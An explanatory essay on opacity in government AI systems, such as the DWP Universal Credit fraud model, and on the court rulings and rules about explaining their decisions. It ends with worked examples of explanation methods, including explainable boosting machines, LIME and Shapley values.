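# The black box problem in government AI and the lag in explainability research

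## What makes a government AI system a black box?

Governments use artificial intelligence to select benefit claims for fraud checks, recognise faces, sort medical images and summarise documents. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow, because those workings are secret, too complex, or both. Explainability is how far someone can explain a system's results to a given audience, by any method. For a government, that audience includes both the people affected by a decision and oversight bodies, such as courts, audit offices, legislatures and ombudsmen, which review official decisions from outside the unit that makes them.

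People who make a new claim for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. Before the money goes out, a machine learning model (a program whose rules come from past data instead of a programmer's instructions) estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system dated December 2025, requests with high scores go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. BBC News reported in *Warnings over AI use to risk-score benefit claims* that the payment is held during this review. The black box problem here is whether anyone could explain why the model flagged a particular request, such as one from a claimant who needs the advance for her rent.

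Neither she nor the official handling the request could tell why it had been selected. To guard against human bias, the department sends its staff a mixture of high-scoring requests and requests from a control group, without showing the scores or identifying which requests are which. The official can explain why they rejected a request, but not why they were given it.

The public record would not help the claimant much either. The department describes the input as claim data and the model as a supervised binary classifier, meaning that staff fitted it to past requests with known outcomes and that it sorts new ones into two classes. It withholds the architecture, the training data and even how often the model runs, citing the law enforcement exemption in section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act. Only the department's own data scientists might be able to answer her in terms she would recognise,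 but that depends on the type of model, which outsiders do not know.

One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has looked into reports that the model might use nationality as a risk factor. The IMA protects the post-Brexit rights of European citizens living in Britain. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that officials had shared classified information with it, partly during a site visit, and that this had satisfied it that nationality "or similar" was not used as a risk factor. The IMA could not publish the detail, so readers cannot check the evidence for its conclusion.

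For most people the harm is small. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that an official then approves. The department's most senior official told MPs that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Far more people pass through the model. The department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

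### Secrecy, complexity and the untrained reader

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the complexity of the models, and the reader's lack of technical training. The distinction matters in practice because a disclosure order addresses only the secrecy.

Government AI can be kept secret for commercial or official reasons. Companies guard their models as property, and governments buy a great deal from companies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped develop about 63% of the roughly 1,600 US federal uses of AI for which agencies had recorded who did the development, and 72% of those in full deployment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*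 (2026) that some agencies buy AI as a service, where the vendor runs the system and supplies the outputs. These agencies may never hold the model, and what they may inspect then depends on the licence they negotiated.

Officials justify secrecy by the fear that applicants will game the model, since a fraudster who knows which answers raise the score will give different ones. This is a serious argument for withholding details about information that an applicant controls, such as a declared rent. It is weaker for information that officials can check, such as a date of birth, and weaker still for statistics about how the model treats whole groups of people. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used the argument to withhold such statistics for a time. *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, recorded that the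 department's July 2024 accounts omitted a promised analysis of bias because the department worried that fraudsters would learn how the model works. The department published a fairness assessment a year later, and in December 2025 it still described the model as an effective control. This is only weak evidence that the fear was overdone, because the performance figures behind that description predate the assessment's publication.

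An agency could publish all of a model's code and every number inside it, and the model could still be too complex for readers to understand. Brookings contrasts this with older software, where an administrator can trace step by step why a database query returned something odd. When an AI system flags a person for investigation, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Madalina Busuioc (2020) describes black boxes in both a proprietary and a technical sense, and a single system can be both. The Advances model may be both, but outsiders can't tell whether it is too complex to explain while its architecture remains secret.

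The third source of opacity is the reader's lack of technical training. A statistician can interpret a page of regression coefficients, but most judges, claimants and ministers cannot, and agencies are often short of people who can interpret it for them. Brookings counted more than 56,000 technical job listings by the US federal government since 2016, and just under 3% of them (a little over 1,600) mentioned AI skills.

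### Four kinds of model

Governments use four main kinds of model, and complexity makes some much harder to interpret than others.

A points score is the simplest kind of system. An agency might give a claim two points for a bank account opened in the past month, one for a recent change of address and three for a mismatch in declared income, then check every claim that scores four or more. Each of these inputs is called a variable. Anyone can redo the sum, see which variables brought the claim to four points or more, and work out what would have kept it below four.

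A regression does much the same with finer weights, which software estimates from past cases. In logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, the model computes a total

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a variable and each b its weight, and b₀ is a fixed starting value. It then converts the total into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A weight of 0.7 on "changed address this year" roughly doubles the estimated odds of fraud, since e to the power 0.7 is about 2, and it does so for every claimant alike if the other variables stay the same. The reading gets harder with three hundred variables. It also gets harder when several of them measure nearly the same thing, because the software can then divide a shared effect among them in almost arbitrary proportions. Still, a points score or a modest regression is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough in form that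 its own workings serve as the explanation.

Gradient-boosted trees are built from equally simple parts. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions (is the account less than a month old? is the claimant under 25?) that ends in a number. Boosting software builds one small tree, measures where its predictions miss, builds a second tree to correct the misses, and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. The score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. In a model of 500 trees, each four questions deep, a single claim goes through 2,000 questions and collects 500 numbers. An auditor can follow any one of those steps, but the sum is hard to interpret because the same variable may appear in hundreds of places, raising the score for one sort of claimant and lowering it for another. Analysts accept this because the method often predicts better than a regression on records arranged in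 rows and columns.

The individual steps in a deep neural network mean nothing to a reader. The network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed mathematical function before passing the answer on. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time, over many examples, to reduce the errors. A network that matches faces or analyzes scans may have millions of weights, and its inputs are pixels, which a person would not recognize as reasons. Some networks take named variables instead, so a person can read the list of inputs but still cannot follow how the network turns them into a score.

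A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is also a neural network, usually with billions of weights. Its developer trains it first to predict the next fragment of a text and then to follow instructions. The input is whatever the user supplies, such as a letter or a whole case file, so there is no fixed list of variables to examine. Most services also pick each fragment with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If a user asks the model for its reasons, it generates a fluent explanation the same way it generates any other text, and that explanation may not describe the computation that produced the first answer.

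When nobody can read a model directly, researchers compute a post hoc explanation, one made after the fact. That explanation may sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing what the model actually did. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem, and Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer such models to black boxes of either sort. Her advice is practical for a benefits risk score, where a regression is at least a plausible alternative. It is less useful to an agency that wants a machine to summarise correspondence, because a points score cannot do that. Statistical models with named variables and language models, which have none, therefore need separate treatment.

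### How much governments use them

The fullest counts come from the United States, where an executive order of December 2020 first required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses, in which a system produces text, images or other content, rose about ninefold, from 32 to 282, and from about 6% of the total to a quarter. More than half of the 282 were still being planned, purchased or developed, so the 2024 figure includes many uses that were not yet in operation.

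The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that collects the inventories, released the newest one, for 2025, on 14 April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. About half of these, 1,818, were in deployment or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

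The growth rate is less certain. Both outlets report a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings, which counts 41 agencies, reports 69%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,130. Some of the growth also reflects a change in what was reported. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article in the trade outlet FedScoop, cites a NASA spokeswoman who said the agency had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies; GAO's reviewers worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at Defense.

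A count of AI uses gives little idea of their reach, since one entry may be a tool for a dozen scientists and another a chatbot for a whole department. FedScoop quoted an official at the Office of Management and Budget as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. A low count can also understate reach. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, lists only one machine learning model in use at the Department for Work and Pensions, with four more in development and testing. The model in use scores the requests for advances.

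### Why opacity matters more for a state

A shop's recommendation software may be as unreadable as a benefits model, but a customer who gets a poor suggestion can ignore it. Busuioc's examples of government use are policing, bail, sentencing, immigration and welfare, where the person affected cannot ignore the result. An official can stop her income or send police to her street because of it. Someone turned down by one bank can try another, and a bank that turns down too many good customers loses money and has reason to investigate. A welfare claimant has no rival office to go to, so the welfare office doesn't face that pressure. The difference is one of degree, because a lender or a dominant employer can also do a person serious harm.

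Unlike a shop, a state also owes people reasons for its decisions, often by law. Busuioc adopts a definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process moves from information to explanation to consequences, and each stage depends on the one before. A parliamentary committee that cannot learn why a model picks out certain claims has no basis for deciding whether anyone did wrong.

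An appeal body can question a human official and compare the answers with the file and the written rules, although an official's mind is also a black box to some extent, and people are good at inventing respectable reasons afterwards. A quirk in a model also affects every case the model scores, not just the cases one official handles. Keeping a human in the process does not remove the problem. Busuioc points out that when a model informs an official's decision, two things need explaining: how the model reached its output, and what the official did with it. In the Universal Credit example, the claimant can appeal against the payment decision in the ordinary way, but the Department for Work and Pensions provides no separate process for the model.

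Much government AI doesn't raise these concerns. GAO found that 61% of generative AI uses in 2024 supported internal work such as drafting and finding information. For 2025, federal agencies classified 445 AI uses as "high-impact", or 12.3% of the inventory according to Brookings. A use gets that label if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision, so the label can leave out a system that only selects cases for an official to examine.

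## What must a government be able to explain, and to whom?

The claimant whose advance is on hold wants to know why the model picked out her request. The official with her file, a judge, an auditor and a member of parliament may have different questions about the same model, and an answer that satisfies one person can be useless to another.

### Five audiences

The person affected needs to know whether the agency had the right information in her case, which parts of it counted against her, and what she could dispute or correct. A general description of the model doesn't help her much, and neither does its code. Sometimes the reason she was selected has nothing to do with her conduct. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, mixes requests from a control group with the high-scoring ones, so some people are selected only for comparison.

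A court asks whether the agency acted lawfully, including whether it relied on something the law forbids and whether the person had a fair chance to answer. The judge needs enough material to test the agency's account of its own system, because otherwise she has to take the word of one party to the case.

Auditors look at all the cases together. They want to know whether the model works as well as the agency believes, whether someone else could rerun it and get the same numbers, and whether it is worth the money. Explanations of single cases hardly help them, because an agency could give a plausible reason for every flag and still flag the wrong people.

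Legislators mostly want to know who made the choices. The cut-off score in a fraud model determines how many honest people will wait for their money so that the agency can catch a given number of dishonest ones. Setting that score is a policy decision, even when a data scientist does it, and a legislature needs to be able to question the person responsible.

An official who uses a score has to decide how far to rely on it in each case, so she must know what it already takes into account. If the model raised the score because of a recent change of address, and she then treats the move as suspicious in its own right, she has counted it twice. She must also know what the model leaves out, such as the hospital stay that explains the move. The Department for Work and Pensions hides the score from the official, which at least prevents the double counting.

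### The variable-level account

For a model with named variables, a statement of manageable length can answer most of these questions. It is called here a variable-level account. Suppose an agency uses a logistic regression with three yes-or-no variables, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

z = −4.0 + 1.1 × (new bank account) + 0.7 × (changed address) + 1.6 × (income mismatch)

The agency checks every claim with an estimated fraud probability of 30% or more. A claimant with all three characteristics has z = −0.6, which converts to a fraud probability of about 35%, so an official checks her claim. A full explanation would cover six things.

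1. The variables and their sources. The agency took the account's opening date from the bank, the address from the claim form and the income from tax records. If the tax record belongs to someone else with the same name, the rest of the calculation is worthless.
2. The direction and weight of each variable. All three raised her score, and the income mismatch raised it most.
3. Whether each variable is lawful and relevant. The agency needs legal power to use the information and some reason to think that it bears on fraud. It also has to consider what a variable may stand in for. People who have fled a violent partner change address too.
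4. What change would have altered the result. Without the change of address, her probability would have been about 21%, and nobody would have checked the claim.
5. Error rates by group. If the model flags 8% of honest claimants under 25 and 3% of older ones, no single claimant can discover that from her own case.
6. Who chose the threshold, and why. With a cut-off of 40%, the same claimant with the same score would have had her money on time.

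An agency can publish the error rates and the reasons for the threshold once for everybody, but it has to work out the weights and the decisive change for each person. With this regression, a clerk could work them out from the formula. With boosted trees or a neural network, the agency would need a post hoc explanation, such as an attribution or a counterfactual explanation. An attribution divides a prediction among the variables, and a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the result. A language model that reads a whole case file has no list of variables, so the account in this form cannot serve as a standard for it.

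No court or legislature discussed below has required all six items for every decision. They have required different items, depending largely on how the agency used the score.

### Loomis: the answers without the weights

In the United States, the main constitutional protection is due process, the rule that government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. Eric Loomis relied on it after a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years of confinement, followed by five years of supervision, for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge also considered dismissed charges about a drive-by shooting, which Loomis denied taking part in. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, which rated him high on all three kinds of reoffending risk it measured. The judge mentioned the scores, along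 with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights used to calculate its scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). His report listed 21 questions and his recorded answers, such as 12 previous arrests, which he could check. He had also seen the same report as the judge and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The court considered it enough that Loomis had many of the variables, even without the weights.

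The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings that the company has kept the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The warnings are true, but a judge who reads them still can't tell whether a particular offender's score of eight should be a six or a nine.

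According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### Houston: a score that costs someone a job

A federal magistrate judge in Texas was less willing to accept a secret commercial model. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests, which the software company SAS turned into a score using its EVAAS system. Broadly, SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The plaintiffs' expert pointed out that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 fall into different categories but do not differ meaningfully.

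In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its code to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that a teacher who tried to recompute her own would fail. The plaintiffs' expert could not recompute the scores either, despite having far more access than any teacher. To correct a mistake, the district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for all its teachers, which might have changed everyone else's score.

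In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their evaluation scores were correct. He wrote that if an agency cannot reconcile a secret algorithm with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. He decided only that the claim could go to trial, and the parties settled that October. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), in the trade magazine American School & University, reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The teachers' national union, the AFT, described the terms as a restriction on the use of such scores.

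The judge treated the correctness of the calculation separately from whether EVAAS measures good teaching, and the district won on the second question. The constitutional test requires only that a policy be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and he held that it lets governments use "blunt tools". So a teacher may be entitled to check the arithmetic behind a score even if the score hardly measures teaching quality. In the terms of the variable-level account, American constitutional law can be much stricter about accuracy than about relevance.

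The results in Wisconsin and Texas differ mainly because the scores played different roles. The Texas judge described the COMPAS score as a non-determinative factor, whereas some Houston teachers had received letters that gave their value-added scores as the reason for dismissal. The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Wisconsin trial judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can test that. The distinction also does little to help people like the Universal Credit claimant, because a model that only chooses whom to check never determines the outcome.

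### Idaho: when everyone can see the weights

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities and sets an annual budget for each person. An assessor visits, fills in a form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing, and enters the answers into a program. The program starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

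Idaho's budget model is about as interpretable as a model gets. The state originally fought disclosure of the method, and the complaint published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019) alleges that officials called it secret while cutting budgets by as much as 42%. But the notices sent to participants included their individual calculations, and the courts still found the notices inadequate. The calculations showed people this year's budget but not why it was lower than last year's. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that a notice must contain enough detail for the person to prepare a defence.

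In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the trial judge in the US District Court for the District of Idaho applied that standard and rejected a third version of the notice because of a tick-box. The box let an assessor record that she had "observed or verified" an improvement without saying which. If she had relied on a relative's remark or a document, the participant would not know what to contest. The court therefore wanted the source of each changed answer as well as the answer itself.

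Assessors also used a copyrighted booklet to score people's abilities, and the state would not let participants use it at appeal hearings. A difference of a few points could change a participant's budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher feared copying and "teaching to the test". The judge weighed these concerns against the risk of error and found that the ban violated due process. He suggested that the state release only the pages a participant needed, under an order restricting their use.

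The most damaging evidence was about the model as a whole, and participants could not have learned it from their individual notices. The state started with 3,512 records but built the program on only 733, about a fifth, because the rest had errors or gaps. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently leaving out a first round of discards.) State officials estimated that the program gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. When the state still let staff reconsider budgets, 62% of the budgets they reviewed went up. Yet the state had never checked how many people received too little. The court held that a tool this unreliable took away people's benefits arbitrarily, and it ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests.

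The court also ordered the state to find a competent person to help each participant with an appeal. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and one coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. That part of the ruling is relevant well beyond Idaho, since an agency can write an accurate explanation that its recipient cannot use. Eight years later the state still had no fair replacement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

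### The Netherlands: a court that could not check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law let public bodies link records from 17 broad categories, including work, housing, tax and benefits, and check them against a risk model. A match could produce a risk report, which marked a person as worth investigating. Civil rights groups, two individuals and a trade union federation sued the state.

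The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies, but the claimants suspected it was closer to data mining. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not assess the state's description, because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators and had offered nothing else that the judges could verify. The state argued that citizens might adjust their behaviour if it disclosed them. It did not have to tell people that their records had gone through the system, and a risk report could sit in a register for two years without the person knowing.

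The judges accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify action, and they assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. They still struck down the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the government did not appeal.

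A risk report could not be the sole basis for enforcement action. That limit might have saved the system in the American cases, but the Dutch court held that a report still had a significant effect on someone's private life. Its reasoning therefore extends to models that only select people for investigation. The court did not list what the state should have disclosed. Its ruling concerned the lack of safeguards as a whole, and a government could perhaps comply by letting a trusted body inspect the model in confidence.

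### Dun & Bradstreet: why a formula is not enough

The closest thing to a European standard for what an explanation must contain comes from a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had given the customer a poor automated score. The contract would have cost €10 a month, as the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF noted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and a Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what that meant. The Vienna judges thought the customer should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned.

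By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy the right to an explanation, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the court's press office, the purpose is to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

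The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to how the person's score was produced. A plausible account of why people tend to get low scores is not enough. The ruling does not specify how a company should show that an explanation is faithful when it can't interpret the model.

The right still applies when the information is a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that considers the information secret must take it to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Idaho judge's restricted-use order and the confidential briefing that British officials gave to the IMA follow the same idea. An independent person or body sees the details and decides how much it is safe to tell the affected person.

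The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU court broadened that category in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a score itself counts as an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. A benefits office that approves or refuses claims largely by score would probably meet that test, but one whose staff review each flagged file afresh might not.

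### Written duties to give reasons

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the final decision. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories, which include eligibility for public benefits, policing and migration, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the rules for these categories from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and because Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, people will in practice have to wait until then to use it. Even then, the phrase "main elements of the decision" leaves room for an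 agency to explain what its official thought and say little about the variables the system used.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more specific and already binds federal departments. A department first completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, the department only has to publish a general description on a website. At higher levels, it must give anyone refused a benefit or service an explanation of the system's role, the data and its source, the criteria used, the output and how to interpret it, and the main factors behind the decision. This is close to the variable-level account, but the directive does not require the department to tell people what change would have altered the result or who set the threshold.

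Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons if the applicant asks, and many lenders include them in the refusal. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty is modest in other respects. The regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too long or too short.

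The commentary also covers how a lender that uses a points score can choose which reasons to give. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each variable with the average among people who only just passed, and report the variables with the largest shortfalls. It may lawfully use the average among all applicants instead, even though this can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The rule has still worked for decades, which suggests that lenders can provide an imperfect list of variables on a very large scale, though it is less clear whether the list helps the people who receive it.

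### What auditors ask for

Courts usually see a model after it has harmed someone, and they see only the evidence the parties present, whereas auditors can ask for the whole record. GAO's AI Accountability Framework, published in 2021, groups its criteria under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions and audit procedures for each. The data section matches the first items of the variable-level account quite closely: auditors examine the origin and reliability of the data used to build a model and the agency's choice of variables. The framework also covers bias, the metrics an agency uses to judge performance, human supervision, and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions diverge from the data the developers used.

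The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first issued their joint white paper, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020. It is a technical document for auditors who may need to rerun or rebuild a model. According to the white paper, developers tend to optimise a numerical measure of performance and may neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness, while the managers who commissioned the model may fail to tell them what it is for. Many agencies also depend on consultants and cannot maintain the model after the consultants leave.

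Houston and Idaho would both have failed such an audit on basic points. Houston's school district had never verified a score, and Idaho's officials knew they needed to recalculate their program every year but had not. An auditor could have found either fact without an explanation of any individual result.

GAO's framework is guidance, so agencies don't have to apply its criteria. It also assumes that the agency holds the documents, but Houston did not have them.

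### The case for asking less

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned in its 2020 statement *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* that disclosure can help people game AI systems, particularly those used for enforcement. It treated this as a risk for agencies to weigh against the benefits of openness. That is a better position than the one the Dutch state took in court. The risk of gaming may justify keeping an indicator from the public, but it does not explain why judges should have no way to check the state's description.

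In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets outsiders see everything inside government, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires officials to justify what they do. They argue that American administrative law mostly demands the reasoned kind, and that an agency can provide it for a machine learning model without tracing how the model reached each result. The agency can disclose the goal it set for the model, the type of data it used and the tests that show the model works. Courts generally defer to agencies on technical questions, and in due process cases they weigh the value of extra procedure against the burden it would impose.

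The Wisconsin ruling supports Coglianese and Lehr, and so does the part of the Houston ruling that the district won. The government's losses in Houston and Idaho weaken their view less than they first appear to, because Coglianese and Lehr assume that an agency has validated its model, and neither Houston nor Idaho had. A school district that paid an independent firm to check every score might have kept its algorithm secret and won the whole case.

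The appeals court required Idaho's notices to tell each person why her budget had fallen, and evidence that the program was generally accurate would not have met that requirement. American law therefore seems to require the most explanation when an agency takes away something a person already has, such as a benefit or a job, and much less when a score is only one consideration or only selects someone for a check.

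Much of this law grew out of disputes about secrecy. Northpointe knew its weights, SAS had its equations, Idaho's program was a long sum, and SyRI, if the state described it correctly, was a simple decision tree. None of these cases involved an agency that disclosed everything it had and still could not state how much each variable counted. The judges did not have to decide what such an agency would owe the person affected, or whether an estimate of the weights computed afterward would be good enough.

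## How do explanation methods list the variables behind a prediction, and can the lists be trusted?

Some models need no after-the-fact estimate of how much each variable counted. Looking at those models first makes it easier to see what such estimates can and cannot do.

### Models that a person can read

In the points score described earlier, an income mismatch counts for three points, a new bank account for two and a change of address for one, and staff check any claim with four or more. A claimant with all three has six points. Without the income mismatch she would have three, and staff would not check her claim. Without the new bank account, which supplied a third of her points, she would have four, and staff would still check it. The sum shows exactly how much each variable counted and what would have changed the result.

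An explainable boosting machine also works by addition, but it replaces each variable's fixed weight with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

In a regression, every extra day since a claimant's last move changes the total by the same amount. Here f₁ might start high, fall steeply over the first two months and then stay flat. The software builds the curves from small decision trees, as in gradient boosting, but each tree uses only one variable. It cycles through the variables many times, making a small correction each time, and then adds up each variable's trees to get its curve. Finally, it adds terms for a few pairs of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For yes-or-no outcomes, it converts the total into a probability as logistic regression does.

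To explain the prediction for a claim, an analyst reads the height of each curve at the claimant's value and lists the heights. These are the numbers the model added, so the list is faithful. Amsterdam chose this type of model for a trial on welfare applications. But a model with a hundred variables has a hundred curves, and very few people will look at them all. In *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, counts additive models and decision trees as broadly interpretable but warns that a very deep tree or a very long list of rules is also hard to follow.

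### One claim, three explanations

Suppose an agency can run a model but cannot see how it works. The model estimates the chance that a claim contains an error from three yes-or-no variables: an income mismatch (A), a recent address change (B) and a missed appointment (C). Its outputs are as follows.

| Variables present | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.14 |
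| C | 0.12 |
| A and B | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.34 |
| B and C | 0.16 |
| A, B and C | 0.60 |

Staff check every claim that scores 0.40 or more. One claimant has all three characteristics, so her claim scores 0.60 and staff check it. A claim with none of them scores 0.10, which leaves a difference of 0.50 to explain. The agency could publish the whole table for three variables, but a table for 30 yes-or-no variables would have more than a billion rows, so analysts need a way to summarise it.

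LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around a single case. It makes variations of the claim by changing some of its variables, runs the black box on each one, and gives more weight to variations that resemble the real claim. It then fits a small regression to the results and presents the regression's coefficients as the explanation.

The example has only eight possible variations, counting the claim itself. If each difference from the real claim halves a variation's weight, the regression gives about 0.35 to the income mismatch, 0.17 to the address change and 0.06 to the missed appointment. If the analyst changes only the measure of similarity, so that each difference cuts the weight to a tenth, the numbers rise to 0.41, 0.24 and 0.09.

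The small regression may be a poor stand-in for the model. With the halving rule, it gives a claim with none of the three characteristics a chance of about −2%, while the real model gives 10%. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends checking how accurately the stand-in mimics the black box near the case in question. With larger models, LIME also has to draw its variations at random, so two runs can produce different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks and reports that LIME was less stable than Shapley values when used to audit a model on artificial data.

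Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Applied to a model, the method starts with none of the variables present, adds them one at a time and records how much each one raises the output. The increase depends on the order, so the method averages it over every order.

| Order of adding | Increase from A | Increase from B | Increase from C |
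|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| B, A, C | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| C, A, B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The three averages add up to 0.50, exactly the difference between her score and that of a claim with none of the characteristics. The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

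φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every group S of variables that does not include i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i, and the second is how much i raises the output when the variables in S are already present. For the income mismatch, the sum is ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.36 + ⅙ × 0.22 + ⅓ × 0.44 = 0.31.

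In effect, the formula divides every joint effect equally among the variables that produce it. The income mismatch alone adds 0.20 and the address change alone adds 0.04, but together they add 0.40, so each gets half of the extra 0.16. The formula also gives equal credit to variables that have identical effects and no credit to a variable that never alters v. Since the number of groups doubles with every new variable, software usually avoids evaluating them all. In the popular SHAP package, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of groups, and TreeSHAP calculates them using the structure of decision trees.

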